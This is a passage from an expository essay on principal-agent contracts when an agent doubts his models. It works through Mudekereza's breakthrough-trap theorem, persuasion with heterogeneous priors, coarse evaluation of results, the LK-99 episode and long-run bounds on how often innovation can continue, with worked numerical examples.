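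- S(q) is the model's incentive score, η × v(q) + β × (v(q) − v(routine)), where v is the agent's valuation of his pay before effort costs.
- η is the amount she would save if the agent required one unit less utility to take the job.
- β is the amount she would save, per unit, if the new project needed a slightly smaller advantage over the routine one.

The principal therefore puts more weight on models that make the contract attractive to the agent and cheap for her. She gives every model some weight, because an exponential is always positive.

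In the example with the 80% and 10% models, each model has a baseline weight of 0.5, λ is 1 and the extra effort is 0.1. As before, a unit of utility costs one unit of money, and the manager pays only for success. When ρ = 1, her best bonus is 0.97. It is worth 0.69 to the scientist under the high model and 0.06 under the low one, a difference of about 0.62. It costs the manager 0.78 on average under the high model and 0.10 under the low one, a difference of 0.68. η is 1, because an extra unit of base pay costs one unit and raises the scientist's valuation by one, and β is 1.12. The exponent for the high model therefore exceeds that for the low one by 2.12 × 0.62 − 0.68, or about 0.64. Since e^0.64 is 1.9, the odds on the high model rise from 1 to 1.9, and the manager announces a weight of 0.65 on it.

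| ρ | Announced weight on the high model | Success bonus | Extra pay to cover his doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (she can't move the weights) | 0.50 | 2.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The principal gains a lot from even a little freedom to choose the weight. Near the baseline, the bonus is large and the scientist discounts it heavily, so a small rise in the weight saves her much more than she loses in credibility.

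The result changes if the principal may also pay for failure, as Mudekereza's static model allows. With ρ = 1, her cheapest plan is to pay about 0.7 for a failure and announce a weight of only 0.44 on the high model. The new project already fails slightly more often than the routine one, so making it look even more likely to fail is a cheap way to turn pay for failure into a reward for choosing it. She loses nothing by this pessimism because the problem counts the wages she pays and her credibility, but not what a success is worth to her. The plan would not work if the agent could fail by idling, but it shows that the formula need not favour good news.

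### Announcing a weight she doesn't believe

The table is not a guide to how far a manager would exaggerate. Mudekereza calculates the manager's expected wages under the prior she announces, so she has to plan as if she believed it. At ρ = 1 she expects to pay an average bonus of 0.54, but the average will be 0.44 if the baseline of 0.5 is right. The scientist's pay, after subtracting his extra effort, will then average 0.04 less than he could have earned elsewhere, even before he makes any allowance for doubt.

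A manager who knew the baseline was right and meant to deceive him would calculate her wages under the baseline. Those wages would not depend on the weight she announced, so W(q) would drop out of the exponent. In this example she would announce 0.67 instead of 0.65. The difference is small here, but this case rests on a different assumption about what she knows, and Mudekereza's proposition doesn't cover it.

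She also faces no constraint like Bayes plausibility. Her best pilot study persuades the scientist only seven times in eight, but she can announce a weight of 0.65 for every project. Only the assumed credibility cost limits her. In the model, the scientist accepts a weight of 0.80 as fully as one of 0.50, and the manager bears the whole cost. In a real laboratory he might stop believing her, which would also affect every later roadmap. Without some measurement of ρ, she can use the formula to find which way to move the weights but not how far.

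### When each side keeps its own prior

The agent may also refuse to adopt the principal's weights. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender and a receiver who openly disagree about the state. The sender can't change the receiver's prior, so she has to influence him through an experiment. The sender and receiver agree on how the experiment works, and each gives every state positive probability. Alonso and Câmara suggest that such disagreement can arise when there is too little experimental evidence or history to settle the matter, which is usually the case with a new project.

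Since the sender and the receiver see the same evidence, the receiver's posterior odds between two states equal the sender's multiplied by the ratio of his prior odds to hers. Suppose the manager sincerely gives the high model a weight of 0.7 and the scientist gives it 0.5. Her prior odds are 7/3 and his are 1, so after any result his odds are 3/7 of hers. She would choose the same pilot study as before, which returns "go" for every sound idea and 75% of unsound ones. After a "go", her weight on the high model is 0.76 and his is 4/7, just enough for him to try the project. She expects a "go" 92.5% of the time, while he expects one 87.5% of the time.

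The sender's own posteriors must still average to her prior. Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement therefore gives her no new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. But it changes how likely she thinks each result is, which can make an experiment worth running when it would be useless under a common prior.

In the main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects the policy to bring his agency.

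| Benefit to the agency | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

He expects a benefit of 1.7 and she expects only 1.1, so his optimism already suits her. If a test revealed the exact benefit, she would expect his effort to fall to 1.1 on average. But she can choose a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5, the middle value. His effort drops to 1.5 if it is, and rises to 1.83 if the test rules that value out. He gives the second result a probability of 0.6, so he expects his effort to stay at 1.7 on average. She gives it a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average of 1.8.

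Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on his expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with his action. She can gain even if she wants to make him as badly off as possible. With two states, she may not be able to. For example, if she wants a low action exactly when the evidence favors a high one, every result moves his action away from what she wants, whatever their priors.

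The politician's test is unusual because it groups the best and worst cases together. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) considers more ordinary tests, in which a higher result always points towards higher states. It assumes that the sender's payoff rises with the receiver's expectation at a constant or falling rate, and that the receiver's prior is more favourable than the sender's in a strong sense. The sender then prefers less informative tests, and the best of them reveals nothing. A politician limited to ordinary tests should therefore give the bureaucrat no information.

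This result also applies to the manager who announces a weight she doesn't believe. If she privately holds 0.5 but the scientist has accepted 0.7, he is more optimistic than she is and already willing to try the project. A pilot study could only dissuade him, so her exaggeration gives her a reason to avoid testing the idea.

A mistaken prior can make a receiver harder to persuade. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) describe a company that cares only whether a factory is profitable and a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. The two qualities tend to go together, but the company treats them as independent, so it underestimates how often its interests coincide with the consultant's. She therefore has to offer stronger evidence of profitability before it will continue. Compared with having the correct prior, the company makes the right choice more often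 (64% of the time instead of 60%), and the consultant gets the decision she wants less often (91% instead of 95%). Senkov and Kerman show that the mistake helps the receiver only when it makes the states in which the two sides agree look less likely than they are, and that otherwise it can leave him worse off.

### Evidence that a worldview rules out

Reweighting assumes that the agent gives the true state some weight. If he gives it none, no result he thought possible can raise that weight, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the result, and the product is still zero. If every model he considers gives the result a probability of zero, Bayes' rule divides by zero and yields no posterior.

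*Hide or Surprise* (Galperti, 2015) models a persuader who considers possibilities that her audience has ruled out. She can hide what she knows and work within the audience's existing worldview, or present evidence that the audience considers impossible. The published version, *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019), starts from the finding that people are often reluctant to give up a worldview. It shows when the persuader does best to change that worldview, and when and how she conceals the evidence against it.

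A manager with an incomplete roadmap may therefore prefer concealment to reweighting the models or widening their range. If the laboratory finds a mechanism that none of its models includes, she can add a model or leave the scientist with the old list. Adding one may improve his decisions, but he also learns that the original list was incomplete.

Mudekereza's models avoid the division by zero because each gives every outcome a positive probability. So the scientist can always update his weights, even after a result that is unlikely under every model. But such a result also makes him doubt the whole set of models, and that doubt can grow even when the result is a success.

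## Why an early success can end innovation

So far the scientist's doubt, λ, has been fixed. In a two-period model, Mudekereza lets it depend on how well the roadmap explained the first result. The scientist still reweighs the models with Bayes' rule, so after a success on the new project he puts 0.89 on the high model. But if even the best model on the list gave that result only a moderate probability, he trusts the whole list less, and any pay that depends on results is worth less to him. A success can therefore make him more optimistic about the project and also make it harder to pay him to continue.

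### How one result changes doubt

The updating rule comes from Lanzani. It takes the probability of the results under the best-fitting distribution of any kind, whether or not it is on the list of models, and divides it by their probability under the best-fitting model on the list. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, a standard measure of how badly a set of models fits. Doubt is the log-likelihood ratio divided by the number of results and by the sensitivity constant γ.

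After a single result, the best-fitting distribution of any kind is one that made the result certain. Its probability is 1, so the rule becomes

λ = −(1/γ) × log(highest probability that any model on the list gave to the result).

Let γ be 0.1, an invented figure like the others in the running example. The high model gave a success a probability of 0.8, so doubt after a success is 0.223 / 0.1 = 2.23. The low model gave a failure a probability of 0.9, so doubt after a failure is 0.105 / 0.1 = 1.05. The success causes about twice as much doubt because the low model gave failure a higher probability than the high model gave success. This calculation does not use the weights on the models.

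A success replaces a scientist's old level of doubt with a new one. Doubt becomes 2.23 whether it started at 0.3 or 3, so a scientist who started at 3 becomes less doubtful. Routine work leaves doubt unchanged because it doesn't test the roadmap.

### The most that pay can do

The scientist's new level of doubt changes his incentive capacity, the largest advantage that any pay scheme can give the new project over the routine one. Let b be the extra pay for a success in the second period, negative if the manager pays more for a failure, and let r = e^(−λb). Under a model with success rate θ, the pay is worth more on the new project than on the routine one by

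(1/λ) × log( (0.5 + 0.5r) / (1 − θ + θr) ).

The scientist averages this advantage over the models, using his current weights, and chooses the new project only if the average is at least k, the extra effort that project takes.

With two outcomes, the average never peaks at a moderate value of b, so only two limits need checking. In one, the bonus for success grows without limit (r approaches 0), and in the other, the payment for failure does (r approaches infinity). If w is the weight on the high model, the limits are:

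- with a success bonus, (1/λ) × [ w × log(0.5/0.2) + (1 − w) × log(0.5/0.9) ];
- with pay for failure, (1/λ) × [ w × log(0.5/0.8) + (1 − w) × log(0.5/0.1) ].

After a success, w is 0.889 and λ is 2.23. The first limit is (0.889 × 0.916 − 0.111 × 0.588) / 2.23 = 0.749 / 2.23, or 0.34. The second limit is negative, so paying for failure would be worse than a flat wage. A bonus of 1 gives the new project an advantage of 0.24 and a bonus of 2 gives it 0.32, but no bonus gives it more than 0.34. If the new project takes 0.5 more effort than the routine one, the manager therefore can't get the scientist to continue.

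If his doubt had stayed at 1, the capacity would have been 0.75 and a bonus of about 2.1 would have been enough.

No such limit applies to a scientist who fully trusts the models, because doubling the bonus doubles the new project's advantage. After a success, a bonus of 2.25 compensates him for the extra effort. After a failure, the manager could get him to continue by paying 1.8 more for a failure than for a success.

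The trap is milder than it might be because the model applies the scientist's new doubt to the routine project too, even though he knows that project's success rate and the new project's result provides no evidence about it. If he fully trusted the routine project's 50% success rate, a success bonus would keep its full value on routine work while losing value on the new project. The capacity after a success would then be only about 0.06.

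### The theorem

Mudekereza's Theorem 1 says when this must happen. Let p be the routine success rate, and let the high model's rate, θ_H, be greater than p. Define the threshold

λ* = (1/k) × log( (1 − p) / (1 − θ_H) ).

If doubt after a success is above λ*, the incentive capacity after a success is less than k whenever the low model's success rate is below some cutoff. Mudekereza calls this a breakthrough trap. In the running example, doubt after a success is 2.23, which is above λ* = (1/0.5) × log(0.5/0.2) = 1.83.

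The threshold is the level of doubt at which a scientist certain of the high model would have a capacity of exactly k. If the low model almost rules out success, a success removes nearly all of that model's weight and leaves the scientist almost certain of the high model. To allow for the remaining weight, the proof multiplies it by the largest advantage any contract could create under the low model, then adds the largest advantage any contract could create under the high model. No contract can achieve both advantages, since the high model's needs a huge bonus for success and the low model's a huge payment for failure. Even so, this bound is 0.41 + 0.08 = 0.49 in the running example, just below the effort cost of 0.5.

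The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Because the low model keeps 11% of the weight, the scientist stops once his doubt exceeds 0.749 / 0.5, or 1.50. The trap therefore occurs whenever γ is below 0.149, while the theorem's condition requires γ below 0.122.

The agent therefore never continues innovating after a success, under any contract, so the principal's profit doesn't depend on how much a second success would be worth to her. Mudekereza includes a multiplier A for projects that become more valuable once they have worked, for example because the firm can scale them up. A higher A would make the principal willing to offer a larger bonus, but no bonus would persuade the agent to continue. The principal's best option after the first success is to pay a fixed wage for routine work.

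The trap also removes the reason to try the new project in the first period, because the first attempt was worthwhile only if the project continued after a success. Trying the new project once and then returning to routine work yields 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 expected successes, compared with 1.00 from routine work throughout. A manager who values every success equally therefore shouldn't start the project.

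Mudekereza's scientist works backwards from the second period, so he knows before he starts that a success will make him stop. Mudekereza also proves that the scientist's preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that he never wants to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. Poor planning therefore doesn't explain the result.

The high model matters more than anything else on the roadmap. The table shows different success rates for the high model, with the low model fixed at 10%, γ at 0.1 and the extra effort at 0.5.

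| High model's success rate | Doubt after a success | Threshold λ* | Incentive capacity after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.11 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 2.23 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.51 | 4.61 | 3.95 |

The manager has a reason to exaggerate the success rate in the high model. A higher rate makes a success stronger evidence for that model and also puts the new project further ahead of the routine one. If the laboratory's evidence supports 80% and she writes 95%, a single success will leave the scientist with less doubt than if she had written 80%.

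### What happens after a failure

After a failure, the scientist has a doubt of 1.05 and puts a weight of 0.18 on the high model. The limit with pay for failure is now (−0.182 × 0.470 + 0.818 × 1.609) / 1.05, or 1.17, more than twice the extra effort. Mudekereza concludes that early failure can expand the incentive capacity when the low model's success rate is small.

The manager can do this only by paying more for failure than for success. Any success bonus would favour routine work, because the scientist now thinks the new project will probably fail. To keep him on it, she would have to pay him about 1.4 more for a second failure than for a success. So she can keep him on the project only after a failure, when he should leave it. If he continued after a failure and returned to routine work after a success, he would average 0.80 successes over the two periods.

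The payment would also tempt him to do nothing. Mudekereza leaves idling out of the main model and reports that including it reinforces the trap after a success and weakens the result after a failure. Suppose the scientist can idle and still succeed 25% of the time, as in the earlier example from Manso. Pay for failure can then make the new project worth at most 0.51 more to him than idling. The new project takes 0.5 more effort than routine work, so if routine work took even 0.02 more effort than idling, no contract would get him to continue.

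### Reporting some failures as favourable

One remedy is to make the first result less informative. In Mudekereza's coarse evaluation, the manager commits in advance to a rule for reporting the first-period result. She reports all successes and a fraction f of failures as favourable, and the scientist sees only the report. A favourable report is more likely than a success under either model, so it is less surprising and causes less doubt. Manso's contract also tolerates failure, but through pay rather than evaluation.

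Under the high model, a favourable report has probability 0.8 + 0.2f, so doubt after such a report is −log(0.8 + 0.2f) / γ. To bring doubt down to the threshold of 1.83, the probability must be at least e^(−0.1 × 1.83), or 0.833. The smallest fraction f is then (0.833 − 0.8) / 0.2, or 0.16, which matches Mudekereza's formula.

But reaching the threshold doesn't free the scientist from the trap. With f at 0.16, a favourable report has a probability of 0.246 under the low model, so his weight on the high model rises only to 0.833 / (0.833 + 0.246), or 0.77. The capacity is then (0.772 × 0.916 − 0.228 × 0.588) / 1.83, or 0.31, slightly worse than the 0.34 he would have had after an ordinary success. Doubt is lower than after an ordinary success, but so is his confidence in the high model, which is the one that makes a success bonus attractive. The threshold rests on the assumption that a success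 almost rules out the low model, whereas the coarse report leaves that model with a weight of 0.23.

| Fraction of failures reported as favourable | Weight on high model after a favourable report | Doubt | Largest advantage with a success bonus | Largest advantage with pay for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.23 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
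| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

The capacity reaches the effort cost when the manager reports about 62% of failures as favourable and then pays for failure, or about 77% if pay has to rise with success. She has to report slightly more than this, because at exactly these fractions only an infinite payment would be enough.

By then the scientist learns very little from the report. After a favourable report at 62%, the new project has a 51% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. At 77% the chance is 48%, which is worse than routine work. Over the two periods, the plan yields 0.96 expected successes at 62% and 0.93 at 77%, compared with 0.95 in the trap. So the remedy makes sense only if the manager has a special reason to want the project continued, such as a large A. If a second success in a row counted double, she would gain another 0.325, the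 probability that both attempts succeed.

Mudekereza's second argument for coarse evaluation is that any positive f prevents the trap if the low model's success rate is small enough. A favourable report then leaves some weight on a model that predicts almost certain failure, and the manager can exploit that weight by paying for failure. In the running example with f at 0.16, the low model's success rate would have to be below about 1 in 6,000.

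The rule also works only if the scientist doesn't find out the result himself. A manager could arrange this by having a separate team test the scientist's samples, but a scientist who runs his own experiments usually knows whether they worked.

### Doubt from a single result

The rule raises doubt even when the roadmap is correct. Suppose the only model on the list gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. After one toss, doubt would be 0.693 / 0.1, or 6.9, whichever side came up, even though a single toss is no reason to doubt the model.

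The problem is that the comparison distribution made the result certain, so any model that leaves room for chance fits worse. If a project really succeeds 80% of the time and the list contains only that model, the log-likelihood ratio after one result averages 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50. A success produces 0.223, which is less than half the average that chance alone would produce, so it is no evidence against the model.

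Mudekereza defends the rule as a benchmark of rationality, citing Lanzani. Lanzani proves that an agent who uses it with a suitable constant earns, on average in the long run, almost as much as he could guarantee himself against the worst outcomes, and that if his models are nearly correct, he also earns almost as much as he would from the best action. In some problems, rules that are consistently stricter or more lenient can't achieve both.

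These results concern long-run averages, however, and do not establish what an agent should conclude from one trial. Lanzani's proof also assumes that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes. This rules out problems in which he can learn about an option only by trying it, such as the choice between a routine project and a new one. Lanzani reports that the long-run property extends to these problems if the agent is patient enough. The suitable value of γ also varies from problem to problem.

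One could instead defend the rule as a description of how people reason. Lanzani discusses people who believe in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "law of small numbers" and give a model's early misses the weight a statistician would give long-run ones. A scientist like this might well lose faith in a roadmap after one result. That would be a mistake, though, and the manager could try explaining it to him before redesigning his evaluations.

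The best reply is to treat the first period as a batch of trials. Suppose the scientist makes 20 attempts before the manager decides whether to continue. If 16 succeed, the high model fits perfectly and doubt is zero. If 19 succeed, doubt is 0.94, too low to cause the trap. If all 20 succeed, doubt is 2.23, the same as after one success, and the scientist stops. Here he has good reason to doubt the model, because 20 straight successes have only a 1.2% chance if the true rate is 80%. With a single trial, by contrast, the scientist falls into the trap 80% of the time when the high model is correct.

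Even in this version, the scientist's reaction is strange. The 20 successes suggest that the project is better than the best model on the list predicts, yet he gives more weight to the possibility that it will fail. He does so because λ measures how badly the models fit, not the direction of their error. His caution makes sense only if he suspects that the successes had a cause that might not last, or that they were not what they seemed.

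### LK-99

Mudekereza illustrates the trap with LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a team at a start-up in Seoul announced that the compound was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. All confirmed superconductors need extreme cold or pressure. The team's main evidence was that a sample partly levitated above a magnet and that its electrical resistivity fell tenfold at 104.8 °C.

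Both apparent signs of superconductivity in LK-99 had ordinary explanations, as Garisto reported in *Nature* that August. Researchers at Peking University found that their samples half-levitated because they were ferromagnetic, like iron filings. The University of Illinois (2023) credited its chemist Prashant Jain with identifying an important confounding effect. Jain recognised 104 °C as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes phase, and the recipe for LK-99 leaves copper sulfide behind as an impurity.

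A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then compared two samples as they cooled. Resistivity rose smoothly in the sample with 5% copper sulfide but fell sharply near 112 °C in the one with 70%. Finally, a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators.

The case shows why a scientist might distrust a success, but the doubt arose differently than in the theorem. There, the scientist learns only that the project succeeded, and he becomes doubtful because the best outcome model gave success a probability of 0.8. The researchers who explained LK-99 examined how the apparent success came about. They noticed the exact temperature of the drop and the way one edge of the sample stuck to the magnet, and they made purer material. A breakthrough whose mechanism they understood would have given them no such reason for doubt, however unlikely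 it had seemed beforehand.

Dozens of groups tried to replicate the unexplained success, so it didn't end the research either. A puzzling result can therefore attract effort as well as discourage it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the groups were investigating a claim, not scaling up a product.

The model can include the mechanism if we add outcomes to the list. Suppose the laboratory distinguishes a success that follows the expected mechanism from one that doesn't. Under the high model, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.05. Under the low model, each has probability 0.05, so the overall success rates are still 80% and 10%. Let γ be 1, so that the scientist reacts much less strongly than before, and let pay depend only on whether the project succeeds.

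| First result | Doubt | Weight on the high model | Incentive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by the expected mechanism | 0.29 | 0.94 | 2.86 |
| Success by an unexplained mechanism | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

With an effort cost of 0.5, the scientist continues after the first kind of success and stops after the second. This is much closer to the LK-99 story than a model with two outcomes. The manager can also pay for the tests that would explain the result, which is more useful than disguising failures. Mudekereza notes that a verifiable intermediate outcome can also help to prevent the trap.

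The longer list makes the problem with chance worse, though, because the more detail a laboratory records, the less probable any exact record becomes, even under a correct model. If the laboratory recorded the temperature of every change in resistivity to a tenth of a degree, the scientist would doubt all his models whatever he saw. To avoid this, the rule would have to subtract the amount of doubt that a correct model would produce by chance.

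## How often innovation can continue when the models are wrong

Most of the doubt after a single result comes from chance. Over hundreds of results, chance averages out, and the remaining doubt reflects error in the models. Suppose the new project's true success rate is 65%. The roadmap includes only two models, with success rates of 80% and 10%, so both are wrong.

### Where beliefs settle

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when a Bayesian's models are wrong, beliefs concentrate on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth as data accumulate. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of the question, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to far larger sets of models.

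In the running example, each success on the new project multiplies the odds on the high model by 8, and each failure multiplies them by 2/9. If 65% of attempts succeed, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.65 × 2.08 − 0.35 × 1.50 = 0.83 per attempt. After 100 attempts, the scientist is practically certain of the high model. This is consistent with the divergences, since the truth is 0.061 from the high model and 0.886 from the low one.

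The closest model may still lead to bad decisions, as it did for Lanzani's gambler. The high model is closer whenever the true success rate is above 42%. If the rate were 45%, innovation would be worse than routine work, but the scientist would still become certain that the rate was 80%.

The log-likelihood ratio against the roadmap as a whole, per attempt, also tends to a limit, which is the smallest divergence, here 0.061. Once the record shows about 65% successes, each further success lowers the total evidence against the roadmap by log(0.8/0.65) = 0.21, and each failure raises it by log(0.35/0.2) = 0.56. A success reassures the scientist because it brings his record closer to the 80% he was told to expect, whereas in the two-period case a first success could stop him from continuing.

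### The upper bound

Mudekereza's Theorem 2 uses these limits to bound α, the share of periods an agent can spend on the new project. The contract now runs forever, and the agent cares less about later periods than about the current one. D denotes the smallest divergence.

1. After T periods the agent has made αT attempts, which have produced evidence of about αT × D. Routine work adds almost nothing in the long run, because he knows its success rate.
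2. His doubt λ is the total evidence divided by γT, so it tends to αD/γ.
3. By then he is certain of the closest model. If that is the high model, the largest advantage any pay scheme can give the new project is log(0.5/0.2) / λ.
4. This advantage must be at least k, the extra effort, so his doubt can't exceed log(0.5/0.2) / k. Call this ceiling λ̄.
5. Putting the two together, αD/γ ≤ λ̄, or α ≤ γ × λ̄ / D.

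The proof is hardest for an agent who looks ahead. His choice today affects his doubt tomorrow, so he might avoid the new project to keep that doubt low. Mudekereza shows that this motive fades as the record grows, because each new attempt changes the record less. The proof requires bounded pay and a single closest model.

With an effort cost of 0.5, the ceiling on doubt, λ̄, is 1.83. If γ is 0.02, the bound is 0.02 × 1.83 / 0.061, or 60% of periods. A scientist who worked on the new project all the time would reach a doubt of 3.05, and no pay scheme could give the project an advantage of more than 0.30. At 60% his doubt is 1.83, and the largest advantage is exactly 0.5, equal to the effort cost. Reaching that advantage would take an infinite bonus, so the share he can achieve is below 60%.

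In the bound, γ depends on the agent, D on the roadmap, and λ̄ on the project. If the agent reacts half as strongly to unexplained evidence, the bound doubles. λ̄ rises if the work takes less effort or if its predicted results differ more from those of routine work.

A change to the roadmap can affect both D and λ̄. If the manager corrects the high model from 80% to 70%, λ̄ falls from 1.83 to 1.02, but D falls from 0.061 to 0.006, and the limit disappears. If she raises the high model to 95%, λ̄ rises to 4.61, but D rises to 0.43, and the limit drops to 21%. Exaggerating the high model makes a single success less troubling, but over many attempts the scientist finds out how wrong the model is.

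When the bound is below 100%, an agent who keeps returning to the new project must also keep returning to routine work. Mudekereza calls this alternation an innovation cycle. The theorem doesn't determine how long each phase lasts, and it assumes that the agent never gives up the new project for good. The bound is only an upper limit, so a manager may prefer less innovation than it allows.

### Two sources of doubt

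With γ at 0.1, the value used for the one-success result, the bound is 300%. It therefore doesn't bind, and the models' error alone would never stop the scientist. (Mudekereza's long-run formula counts periods slightly differently, so a γ of 0.1 in the two-period model corresponds to 0.05 in the long run. The bound is then 150%, which doesn't bind either.)

Yet at this value a single success stops him. His doubt after one success is 2.23, while after many attempts at the new project it would settle at 0.61, low enough for pay to create an advantage of up to 1.50. Mudekereza describes the two-period trap as an early form of the long-run problem, but in this example they have different causes. The trap comes from judging the models on one result, so a longer record removes it, whereas the long-run limit comes from the error in the models, which more data only confirm.

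A manager who sees a scientist become discouraged therefore needs to know how long his record is. The remedy is a larger batch of attempts if the record is short, and a corrected roadmap if it is long.

The long-run limit can protect a scientist from a bad project but can also hold back a good one. The table keeps the original roadmap, with γ at 0.02 and the effort cost at 0.5.

| True success rate | Closest model | Divergence D | Largest share of periods on the new project |
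|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.154 | 42% |
| 45% | 80% | 0.297 | 12% |
| 65% | 80% | 0.061 | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | No limit |
| 95% | 80% | 0.094 | 39% |

Doubt is useful when the true success rate is 45%. With a bonus of 2, a scientist who trusts his models would become certain of the 80% model and stay on the project forever, while one who doubts them can spend at most 12% of his time on it. But the limit is lower for a project that succeeds 95% of the time than for one that succeeds 65% of the time, or even 30%, which the manager could sustain only by paying for failures. As with the run of 20 successes, the scientist's doubt doesn't depend on whether his models are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

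### Three ways to react to a poor fit

The result also depends on how the agent turns evidence into doubt. Lanzani distinguishes three types of agent, which Mudekereza adopts. Suppose each works on the new project in every period and the true rate is 65%.

- **Lenient.** This agent blames too much of the misfit on chance, and his doubt tends to zero. He ends up maximising expected utility under the closest model, so a large enough bonus always motivates him. He is the agent of Manso's theory, except that he may be certain of a false model.
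- **Demanding.** This agent expects results to match the models quickly, and his doubt grows without limit. In one of Lanzani's examples, he divides the total evidence by the square root of the number of results. His doubt would pass 1.83 after about 900 attempts and keep rising. In the end he judges a contract by its lowest payment alone.
- **Statistically sophisticated.** This agent follows the rule used so far, and his doubt tends to D/γ.

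Theorem 2 applies only to the last type. If one of the models is true, D is zero and the agent's doubt disappears. Otherwise, some doubt remains no matter how much data he collects.

### Why would routine work calm him?

Suppose the scientist has made 100 attempts at the new project, with 65 successes, and γ is 0.02. His doubt is 3.05, so no contract can get him to continue. About 66 periods of routine work would lower it to 1.83. He would learn nothing about the new project during those periods, and his doubt would fall only because he divides the same evidence by a larger number of periods.

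If he averaged the evidence over his attempts at the new project alone, routine work wouldn't lower his doubt. It would stay at 3.05, and he would stop for good. For any γ below 0.033 he would eventually give up the new project, and for any γ above that he could work on it all the time, so he would no longer alternate between it and routine work.

Under this formula, a short spell of routine work may not lower the scientist's doubt at all. The formula also compares routine results with the best possible fit, and any single result of a project with a 50% chance of success adds 0.69 to the evidence. With γ at 0.1, if a scientist had one success and then did one period of routine work, his doubt would rise from 2.23 to 4.58, whether the routine work succeeded or failed. The two-period model avoids this by assuming that routine work leaves doubt unchanged.

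Averaging over everything the agent does has some merit. Lanzani's justification concerns the agent's average payoff over all periods, and an error about a project he rarely tries lowers that average only slightly. Averaging also makes sense when one model covers every action. A central bank whose model predicts inflation well under a cautious policy has some reason to trust that model under a bolder one.

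The scientist's case is different because his roadmap makes separate predictions for the two projects, so he learns nothing about an unfamiliar process from the success of a familiar one. Lanzani's main proof excludes this kind of choice, and its agent, unlike Mudekereza's, considers only the current period. The proof therefore supports averaging as a good long-run policy in some problems, but it doesn't show that a scientist should regain confidence in a new project by not working on it.

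He might also return because he has forgotten his bad results, which would calm him over time whatever he did. Or the laboratory may have revised its roadmap while he was away, in which case the models would have changed.

### Other accounts of learning and cycles

Berk's result takes the source of the data as given, but the scientist's own choices determine what he observes. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo account for this in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), where the agent's action is optimal given his beliefs, and his beliefs rest on the models closest to the data that this action generates. A trusting scientist is in such an equilibrium if he stays with a project that succeeds 45% of the time because he believes it succeeds 80% of the time. So is one who stays with routine work and never finds out that the new project is better.

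An agent may never reach an equilibrium of this kind. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that Berk's result describes beliefs once behaviour has settled, but does not establish whether it will settle. In a 1991 example by Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist with a wrong model of demand switches between two prices forever, because the sales at each price make the other look more profitable.

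*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) summarises a 2017 result by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack about an agent who can experiment but starts from a misspecified prior. The agent's beliefs converge if the agent considers only the present, but may not if the agent is patient.

In these examples the agent changes course because his beliefs change. In Mudekereza's account, however, the scientist's belief can stay fixed on the high model while his doubt about its accuracy rises and falls. Lanzani had already found such cycles in a model of monetary policy. A central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy, and its model omits the extra variability in inflation that the aggressive one causes. Under the conservative policy the model predicts well, so the bank's doubt falls and it switches to the aggressive policy. Its predictions then get worse, its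 doubt rises, and it switches back. If the bank is sensitive enough to poor predictions, it can't settle on either policy.

Lanzani's theorem is also more specific than Mudekereza's about how the agent divides his time. If the shares of time he spends on each action converge, they must produce just enough doubt to make him indifferent between the actions he keeps using. Suppose the manager fixes the success bonus at 2 and the scientist considers only the current period. With γ at 0.02, he is indifferent when his doubt is 1.62. If he keeps trying the new project, he eventually spends about 53% of his time on it. Because he is nearly indifferent by then, he has little reason to break the cycle.

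The evidence for this kind of doubt is indirect. Lanzani discusses taxpayers who treat their average tax rate as the rate on their next dollar, which makes extra work look more rewarding than it is. Doubt about this simple model would lead them to work less, which is closer to the right amount. In a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, around 40% of people had beliefs that matched the mistake, but fewer acted on them. Lanzani acknowledges that the data could also be explained by everyone making the mistake but responding too weakly to it. Doubt doesn't always improve decisions. A buyer who fails to realise that higher asking prices go with better goods already bids too little, and doubt gives him another reason to stay out of the market.

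Organisations alternate between exploring and routine work, but Mudekereza notes that researchers have attributed these cycles to other causes, including technological change. The timing of each return to new work could help separate the explanations. If technology drives the cycle, teams should return to new work after an outside development, and if beliefs drive it, they should return after new evidence about the projects. Only the averaging of doubt predicts that a team will go back to the same project, with the same roadmap, after a period in which it learned nothing new.

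## Choosing the agent and how much to leave to his judgement

So far the manager has had to work with one scientist. If she has several candidates, she can pick the one whose beliefs suit the task and then decide how much freedom to give him.

### An agent who is less sure than the principal

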